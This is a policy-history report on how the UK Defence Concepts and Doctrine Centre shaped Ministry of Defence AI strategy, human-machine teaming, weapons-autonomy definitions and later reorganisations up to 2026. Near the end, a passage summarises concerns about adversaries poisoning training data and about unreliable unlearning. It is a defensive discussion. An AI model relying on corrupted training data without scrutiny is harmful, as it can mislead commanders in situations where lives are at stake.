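The science strategy also shows that the AI strategy started with the Chief Scientific Adviser's policy staff. They had set up the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and they promised a strategy on AI and autonomy. In 2018 the adviser at the time had signed the foreword to JCN 1/18 with DCDC's director. DCDC's ideas could plausibly have reached the people writing policy through this connection, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

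In the AI strategy, the ministry expected to learn about AI's future "mainly through our S&T programme" and from outside experts, even though it had its own forecasting centre in DCDC. This reliance on other sources may explain why *Global Strategic Trends* is missing from the strategy.

### Human-machine teaming becomes the default

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that human-machine teaming "delivers the best outcomes", citing overall effectiveness, good use of resources, ease of integration, and ease of dealing with problems. It therefore made teaming its "default approach to AI adoption". A footnote on the term "human-machine teaming" refers readers to JCN 1/18.

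Only two of the policy statement's five footnotes cite another published work. One cites DCDC's note JCN 1/18 for human-machine teaming, a central commitment, and the other cites an interview with the computer scientist Andrew Ng about AI as "the new electricity". The ministry could have credited human-machine teaming to the Pentagon, which had used the idea earlier, or to nobody. The citation is therefore much stronger evidence of DCDC's influence than a shared theme would be, though it does not prove that JCN 1/18 persuaded anyone.

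DCDC was also in contact with people working on the subject at the time. In January 2022 the British Army published its approach to robotics, *Generating Human-Machine Teams* (British Army, 2022). The paper thanks the "Defence Concepts and Doctrine Centre" (a slight misnaming of DCDC) and the "Defence Autonomy Unit" for input, review and feedback on the draft. So DCDC and what was evidently the ministry's AI policy unit had commented on the same paper about teaming five months before the policy came out.

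DCDC had argued mainly that good human-machine teams would beat opponents. The ministry also used the idea to offer reassurance about control. It kept the claim about effectiveness but put it in a section on AI-enabled weapons, next to a warning that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable". The strategy gave "ethical and legal reasons" for teaming before mentioning the benefit of combining human inventiveness with machine speed.

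The ministry also dropped JCN 1/18's restriction to narrow AI, although a diagram in its own strategy puts "general AI" at the highly autonomous end of a scale. This may have seemed to have little practical importance in 2022, but it seems more important now. In the UK Ministry of Defence's letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and senior leaders wrote that AI models had gone from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence". If they are right, the ministry should check whether the reasoning behind its default still holds.

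The electricity comparison also shows that the ministry's attitude differed from that of DCDC, which had treated assurance as a limit on how far defence could use AI. The ministry pointed out that people planning a major system decide what they want and deal with safety through design, manufacture and use, rather than first asking whether electricity will make it unsafe. It wanted to treat AI similarly and avoid "early self-imposed limitations".

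The two positions are compatible, since the ministry accepted that some ideas might be impossible to deliver safely. But DCDC's position seems the better starting point, because engineers understand how electricity behaves, which is not yet true of many AI techniques.

### Skills, data, assurance and onshore industry

The strategy covers all four of JCN 1/18's main practical warnings, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it first seems.

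Both documents describe intense competition for skilled people. The ministry promised a head of the AI profession, a skills framework, options for extra pay and more use of specialist reservists. It also wanted leaders to act as smart "customers", much as DCDC had, but did not take up DCDC's idea of a register of security-cleared specialists. The competition was clear to anyone trying to hire machine-learning engineers in 2021, so the ministry could have reached the same diagnosis without DCDC.

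The UK Ministry of Defence also admitted to the kind of data problems DCDC had described, saying its data was often "stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". It promised registers of available data, arrangements to keep data generated by partners accessible to defence, and synthetic datasets for developers who could not see the real ones. But these problems are common in large organisations, and the ministry credited its 2021 digital and data strategies with setting out the main reforms.

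The match with DCDC's work is closer on assurance. The ministry called the difficulty of testing AI a "significant risk" to its objectives. It promised a framework for testing and certifying "both the human and the technical component of Human Machine Teams", with checks continuing after deployment in case systems went on learning. Testing the people as well as the software fits DCDC's argument that poorly integrated operators make a system fragile. But any competent safety engineer would have raised the general problem of testing AI. The ministry also wanted to deliver some algorithms within hours, and that concern with speed is hard to trace to DCDC.

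DCDC's warning about foreign suppliers also has a counterpart in the ministry's plan to divide AI technologies into those that Britain must be able to obtain at home, those it should develop with allies, and those so common that they pose little risk. But this division closely resembles the "Own Collaborate Access" approach, which the ministry attributed to the Integrated Review in the same chapter.

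The 2022 Defence AI Strategy also resembles JCN 1/18 in a few smaller ways. JCN 1/18 suggests that energy-efficient AI chips might become as valuable as the ability to make high-grade steel was in Victorian times. The strategy calls Britain's AI sector as vital as coal and steel were in the industrial age. JCN 1/18 lists greater mass, reach and persistence among the main advantages of AI and robotics, and the strategy lists "mass, persistence, reach and effectiveness".

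Somebody drafting the strategy may well have consulted JCN 1/18. But steel is an obvious comparison for national power, and the note itself quotes an American study by Paul Scharre subtitled *Range, Persistence and Daring*. Each of the four warnings and these similarities could have come from a source other than DCDC.

### The ethical principles came from elsewhere

The policy's main new content is five ethical principles for AI in defence, and their origin is well documented. They apply to everything from office software to weapons.

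- **Human-centricity.** Teams must assess how a system will affect people, including the targets of military action, throughout its life.
- **Responsibility.** There must be clear human responsibility for each system, with defined means of control.
- **Understanding.** The relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible must act to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
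- **Reliability.** Systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The ministry developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the trustworthy use of data and AI. They consulted more than 100 experts over more than 18 months, through interviews, roundtables and workshops, and tested the principles on hypothetical military uses of AI.

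The ministry also convened an ethics panel. Its 15 listed members include academics, engineers, the Chief Scientific Adviser and a lieutenant general, but nobody from DCDC. DCDC staff may have attended the workshops, which drew on experts from across defence, but the ministry did not name the participants.

Some of DCDC's concerns reappear in the 2022 documents. In explaining the responsibility principle, the ministry warned that software that sorts and filters information could complicate human control. DCDC had described the same danger in JCN 1/18, and in *Global Strategic Trends* it had recommended an ethical framework for AI. But the United States and France had published their own principles before Britain did, and NATO was leading a debate on the subject, so by 2022 the ministry had plenty of reasons to write its own principles even without DCDC's recommendation.

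### Defining autonomous weapons

DCDC's doctrine influenced policy earlier and more directly through its definition of an autonomous system. Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, on unmanned aircraft (2017), described such a system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, although a person might still be present.

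This set a very high standard for calling a weapon autonomous. Existing weapons did not understand their commanders' intentions, so the ministry could automate a great deal and still truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons. JCN 1/18 cites the same publication for the ministry's position on lethal autonomous systems.

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It argued that this made it harder for Britain to take part in the international debate, and recommended that experts agree on new wording. DCDC then published JCN 1/18, conceding in the preface that even agreeing on a common definition of these weapons might be difficult. In June, the government replied to the committee that it had no plans to change the definition.

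In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This test depended on what people did, whereas DCDC's definition depended on how much a machine could understand. A weapon with fairly simple software could now be unacceptable if nobody exercised suitable control over it.

A person could exercise suitable control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates, without having to approve each shot. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. The ship might need defences that open fire faster than a human could react, and insisting on live supervision could get the crew killed.

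This test is more useful than DCDC's because it covers weapons that somebody might build. Its weakness is that the ministry decides case by case what is "appropriate", so an outsider cannot easily tell in advance which weapons would fail. The ministry also kept the old assurance that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems", without defining "fully autonomous" separately.

DCDC may have contributed to the new approach, since JCN 1/18 had recommended adjusting a machine's autonomy to the risk and context. But diplomats and campaigners had been debating human control over weapons at the United Nations for years, so DCDC was only one possible source. The ethics panel included Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on the issue, but the ministry stated that the panel had played no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

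One Lords committee had already objected to a poor definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, a second committee complained that the government had no operational definition and asked it to adopt one. The government declined in February 2024. The ministry had explained its reluctance in the 2022 policy, saying that countries would struggle to agree on a definition and that advances in technology might make one redundant.

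### What happened to teaming after 2022

The policy statement had promised that each major part of defence would have an officer accountable for AI ethics. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that turned the 2022 principles into instructions for the teams developing and using AI. It called the accountable officers Responsible AI Senior Officers, and they produced a report in 2025. The ethical side of the policy therefore had its own rules and staff, separate from DCDC's concepts.

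DCDC was still working on human-machine teaming. In *Decision-making*, Walker and Smeddle (2024) asked how people make decisions when teamed with machines. The paper, dated May 2024, was the fourth of five that the centre released to introduce a planned concept on command and control.

The ministry's senior leaders did not mention human-machine teaming in their letter of June 2026. They promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", further work on the legal and ethical framework, and a plan for new doctrine. They also set up a taskforce whose priorities include processing intelligence, automating parts of military planning and fielding swarms of AI-enabled machines. The omission does not show that the ministry has dropped teaming as its default, since a short letter urging staff to use AI need not restate every policy. But the ministry presented teaming as the way to adopt AI in 2022,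 and four years later its leaders emphasised adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries do.

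## How did DCDC, Dstl and the Defence AI Centre divide the work?

The 2022 Defence AI Strategy did not assign DCDC a role by name. The UK Ministry of Defence divided the work among a policy unit, a research agency (Dstl), a new technical centre (the Defence AI Centre, or DAIC), the parts of defence that buy and run equipment, and DCDC's parent, Strategic Command. DCDC could advise all of them but not direct them. The ministry has since split DCDC's work between two organisations and moved the DAIC into a third.

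### The division of labour in 2022

"There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", the ministry wrote. It shared out the work as follows:

- The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a head-office team dating from 2018, set policy on matters such as ethics and how much risk to accept. It acted for the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.
- Dstl led "AI Next", the longer-term research, from early science to demonstrations of military systems.
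- The DAIC helped to turn research into working tools. It also set technical standards and provided shared services.
- Strategic Command had to make AI-enabled forces work together across the five domains. It would also lead the detailed work with military practitioners on applying the "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" policy.
- The services and other budget holders were responsible for most of the delivery.

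The DAIC started work in April 2022. Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) describes it as a collaboration between Defence Digital (which ran the ministry's IT), Dstl and the Future Capability Group (the part of the equipment organisation that explored new technology). At an early meeting, the DAIC's teams compared projects on uncrewed ground vehicles, language software and drones that could navigate more covertly towards a target. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* page lists the same three organisations as the source of the core team.

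Dstl helped set up the DAIC and had plenty of AI work of its own. Dstl's *AI and data science* describes an AI Lab that connected projects across the agency, and a new unit for AI and data science planned for late 2021. Dstl also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on an academic research centre. Dstl's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* describes the centre's research subjects, which included training machines on little data, using AI in wargames and understanding the limits of AI models.

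Dstl and the DAIC could therefore build and test things, while DCDC could only offer arguments about how to use them. Because no single body was in charge of AI, DCDC had many possible readers but had to persuade each one separately. Each command wrote its own response to the strategy, and head office checked those plans against the strategy rather than against any DCDC concept, so a navy planner who disliked JCN 1/18 could ignore it.

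DCDC did have one promising link to senior leadership through the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, who set its priorities and oversaw the AI strategy jointly with the Second Permanent Secretary. The two also chaired the board that was supposed to review progress every year. The Vice Chief could have asked DCDC for a new concept on AI and then pressed the board to act on it, but whether he did is unknown.

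The ministry did not say which part of Strategic Command would work with military practitioners. That job would also have suited DCDC, whose doctrine writers already produced guidance for them.

The ministry also did not name a body to write new concepts for AI, though it expected experiments to produce "new operational concepts and doctrines". It promised an "AI Concept Playbook", in which the DAIC would set out the applications most likely to change how forces operate. The playbook's subject was close to DCDC's, but it was meant to give project teams and companies ideas, whereas DCDC writes concepts to argue for a way of fighting. DCDC's main concept on AI was four years old by then.

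In *Bright Prospects*, a study of British defence AI for a German university, the outside expert Kenneth Payne (2022) called British conceptual work on the subject "nascent, with little formal doctrine as yet". He wanted the next generation of doctrine to cover how AI might change the way different kinds of forces fight together. He knew of JCN 1/18's subject and of the 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, although he credited the latter to the air force instead of DCDC. He named the Defence Academy and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, as centres of British thinking about AI in war. He may have been counting DCDC as part of the Academy, its neighbour at Shrivenham. Even so, DCDC does not seem to have been prominent in the debate by 2022.

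### DCDC's links with Dstl and the DAIC

DCDC's work with Dstl is fairly well documented. DCDC learned from Dstl's trials how many machines one operator could handle, and JCN 1/18 used this finding in its argument. Dstl also helped build the alternative future worlds in the 2018 *Global Strategic Trends*.

DCDC's concepts also informed research, since the ministry's 2020 science strategy named the centre's Future Force Concept as context for its research priorities. Dstl's *Defence guidance for integrated working* (2023) is a later example of concepts, research and doctrine informing one another. It is for defence staff who work with other government departments, mainly overseas and in situations short of war. It followed the Integrated Operating Concept, drew on research within defence, and was meant to contribute to forthcoming doctrine on "integrated action".

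The guide's web page gives a Dstl contact address, which suggests that Dstl managed the work, but no authors are named. According to the page, the guide is "not doctrine itself". The guide is about cooperation between departments, so it is evidence of a general working relationship between researchers and doctrine writers, but it contains little about AI.

No comparable link between DCDC and the DAIC appears to be public. The DAIC's account of its core team does not include DCDC, and the ministry did not mention it when describing the DAIC's partners in the strategy. Both bodies were part of Strategic Command, the DAIC through Defence Digital, so their staff could easily have talked informally without leaving a public record. But if DCDC's ideas about human-machine teaming reached the DAIC's engineers, they most likely did so through Dstl or through the 2022 policy, which had made teaming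 the default.

### What happened to DCDC

On 1 July 2024 Strategic Command launched an Integration Design Authority, and DCDC became Defence Futures. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Defence Futures had teams for concepts, foresight, and research and challenge. It also had lawyers who reviewed new weapons and methods of warfare and maintained the armed forces' manual on the law of armed conflict. This legal work gave Defence Futures a more direct part in decisions about weapons than its concepts did, although the ministry did not say whether the lawyers had reviewed any weapons that used AI.

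Defence Futures published the seventh *Global Strategic Trends*, which looks ahead to 2055, and a companion paper on its implications for the Nordic region. The ministry then used the forecast as context for its next concept on command.

The organisation lasted about a year in this form. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 was part of a wider reorganisation that ministers called Defence Reform. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the Chief of the Defence Staff would command the heads of the services for the first time and lead a new Military Strategic Headquarters. This would be the single point for force design, or deciding what forces Britain should have. The government announced in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) that Strategic Command would become the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. The new name reflected the command's leadership in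 cyber warfare, which the review had asked defence to take more seriously.

Defence Futures became Defence Futures and Force Design, inside the new headquarters. The UK Ministry of Defence gives its mission as "to design the forces Defence needs", which is much more ambitious than DCDC's stated aim of informing strategy. The new organisation still does foresight and writes concepts, which now look about 15 years ahead, compared with about 20 under Defence Futures. It also has a branch that studies the military problems of the next five years.

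Joint doctrine moved from DCDC to the Integrated Warfare Centre. The Ministry of Defence's *Integrated Warfare Centre* page places the doctrine writers there alongside teams that collect lessons from operations, run training, and develop wargames and simulations. The centre also works on concepts and on improving the current force, so its work overlaps with DCDC's. Dstl and Defence Digital are among its listed partners.

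The move to the headquarters probably gives DCDC's concept writers more influence than they had at Shrivenham, since they now work for the officer who decides the shape of the forces. But DCDC had called itself an independent think tank, and people who help design a force may find it harder to publish criticism of the design. The new arrangement is easier to justify for doctrine, because AI systems change quickly and writers who sit beside the people collecting lessons should find out sooner when their guidance is out of date.

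### The command and control project

DCDC's most substantial recent work on AI is about command and control, or how commanders decide what to do and get it done. Its 2024 note on how human-machine teams make decisions is one of five preparing for a new command and control concept, and shows how DCDC's thinking had developed since 2018.

The writers considered greater use of these teams inevitable and desirable, because people cannot keep up with the amount of data that modern operations produce. But they worried about how the machines might fail. Nobody can easily explain how a large neural network reached its answer, even with access to its code. Language models also "hallucinate", presenting false statements as fact. At the time of writing, the best public model did this in 2.5% of cases on one leaderboard.

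That number is now very old by AI standards, but another of the note's concerns has nothing to do with model quality. An enemy can hide information. A human analyst may suspect something is missing and guess what it is, whereas a model trained on the available data may confidently mislead its users. The enemy can also corrupt the training data. Developers can then try to make the model forget what it learned from the bad data, either by retraining it from scratch, which is expensive, or by an approximate method that may not remove everything. The note described these methods as too uncertain for situations where people might die, and said it was unclear who would be responsible when a model made a mistake.

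The note cites a Dstl publication for techniques that help machines learn from little data. This is a small sign that Dstl's research was still reaching DCDC in 2024.

DCDC had expected to publish the full concept in late 2024, but it came out in September 2025 as the Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), or Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25 (JCCN 1/25). The director of the Integrated Warfare Centre issued it, although the contact address belongs to Defence Futures. The publications it lists as underpinning it include the five notes, the seventh *Global Strategic Trends*, the Strategic Defence Review and JCN 1/18, the concept on human-machine teaming that DCDC had published seven years earlier.

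The Ministry of Defence argued in JCCN 1/25 that British command arrangements were wrong for the wars it expected. Large, fixed headquarters like those used on recent operations would be easy targets for long-range missiles and drone swarms. Outsiders found the hierarchies of authority hard to understand, yet commanders increasingly had to work with companies, allies and other departments they could not give orders to. The ministry wanted command to be resilient, networked, adaptable, integrated and "artificial intelligence-enabled".

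The ministry expected AI tools to help people make sense of large amounts of ambiguous information at machine speed, protect against faulty decisions, keep plans in line with strategy and catch breaches of policy or law. It didn't want AI in every part of command, and listed cost, energy use, technical failure and enemy deception as reasons for caution. People had to "remain at the heart" of command to exercise judgement, maintain ethical limits and keep command working when the technology was damaged or lost.

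The last of these reasons seems the strongest, because it would hold however good the models became. A headquarters that scatters into small groups to survive will sometimes lose its connection to the software it relies on. Its staff will then have to plan without the software, and will do it badly unless they have practised.

The ministry's hope that AI would protect against faulty decisions is harder to reconcile with the 2024 note. Software that checks a plan against the law is useful only if staff know how often it is wrong, and the note expressed doubt that anyone could predict a model's behaviour in a changing environment.

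JCCN 1/25 also covers a much shorter period than JCN 1/18, which looked 17 years ahead, to 2035. The new concept stops at about 2030 because the ministry thought the pace of change would probably invalidate any assumptions about later years. This shorter range is reasonable for software but awkward for everything else. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that until recently the ministry took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, which is longer than the period a five-year concept covers. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month fast track for buying software and AI, which makes short-range concepts more useful, but warships and aircraft will still need longer-range ones.

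The concept's aims include preventing "disjointed solutions" across defence. This was the old problem of having no single owner. The writers still had no power to impose a solution, so they proposed that defence agree on a plan for putting the concept into practice after publication.

### Where the DAIC went

DCDC's successors joined the military headquarters, while the DAIC moved to the part of the ministry that buys equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, places the DAIC in the Digital Function of the new National Armaments Director Group. The group brings together science, technology, procurement and support, according to the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*.

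The equipment organisation's Future Capability Innovation team ended up in the same group. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) reports that a new body, UK Defence Innovation, absorbed the team. It has a protected budget of £400 million a year.

The reorganisation brought the DAIC closer to the people who buy AI. It also meant that the DAIC's lead organisation and DCDC no longer answered to the same commander. To affect the DAIC's work, a concept now has to pass from the military headquarters to the procurement side.

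One example of the DAIC's work is the Model Arena, a platform where suppliers can have their AI models tested against military tasks before the ministry decides which to consider buying. The DAIC designed it to assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements that include the ministry's directive on dependable AI. The platform deals with assurance, DCDC's main worry in 2018, but the ministry traced it to the Royal Navy's earlier testing of models from several suppliers and did not mention DCDC.

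### Has the ministry delivered the strategy?

The DAU was supposed to lead a refresh of the AI strategy after two years, in mid-2024, but no new version appears to be public. A general election that July and the defence review that followed may explain the delay. In June 2026 the ministry's leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" instead, which may still be in preparation.

In their letter, published by the UK Ministry of Defence, the leaders keep the delegated method of 2022, in which each area of defence writes its own plan in response. Several of the promised tasks look like jobs for DCDC's successors, although the leaders did not say who would do them. These tasks are an outline of the future mix of forces "under increased automation", an assessment of how AI affects deterrence, and a regular study of adversaries' AI and doctrine.

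The Strategic Defence Review set a more concrete goal. *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a digital "targeting web" that will use AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A basic version is due in 2026 and the full web in 2027. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* put planned investment in the web at £1.8 billion, with over £200 million more for AI capabilities. DCDC had called this sort of network a combat cloud in 2018.

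The ministry has now appointed all the AI ethics officers it promised in 2022, according to the UK Defence Journal. But it left individual staff to verify AI-generated information, according to a freedom of information response reported by Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Tracing DCDC's influence on future policy may therefore also require working out which text was generated by AI.

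The government's language suggests that delivery had been slow. In June 2026, four years after the Ministry of Defence promised to adopt AI "at pace and scale", the government launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes this as a move "from strategy and pilots to delivery". The taskforce was exempted from standard financial and procedural controls, which suggests that those controls had not been working well for AI. Sir Richard Knighton, by then Chief of the Defence Staff, said he was determined it would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

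Critics disagree about what could go wrong. Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, found that founders and investors doubted the government could move fast enough, given its procurement record. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) worried about speed itself, as well as secrecy, dependence on contractors and weak safeguards. They could both be right, since a ministry that buys AI slowly can still use it carelessly.

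The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, who also heads the headquarters where DCDC's concept writers now work. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page lists the taskforce's funding as £100 million. It also lists related organisations, including Dstl, UK Defence Innovation and the DAIC, which it calls the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre". Defence Futures and Force Design is not included, though the list may be incomplete and the two teams could be working together anyway. But one of the taskforce's priorities is automating parts of military planning, which is also the subject of JCCN 1/25, and its staff would benefit from reading the warnings in the 2024 note before they begin.
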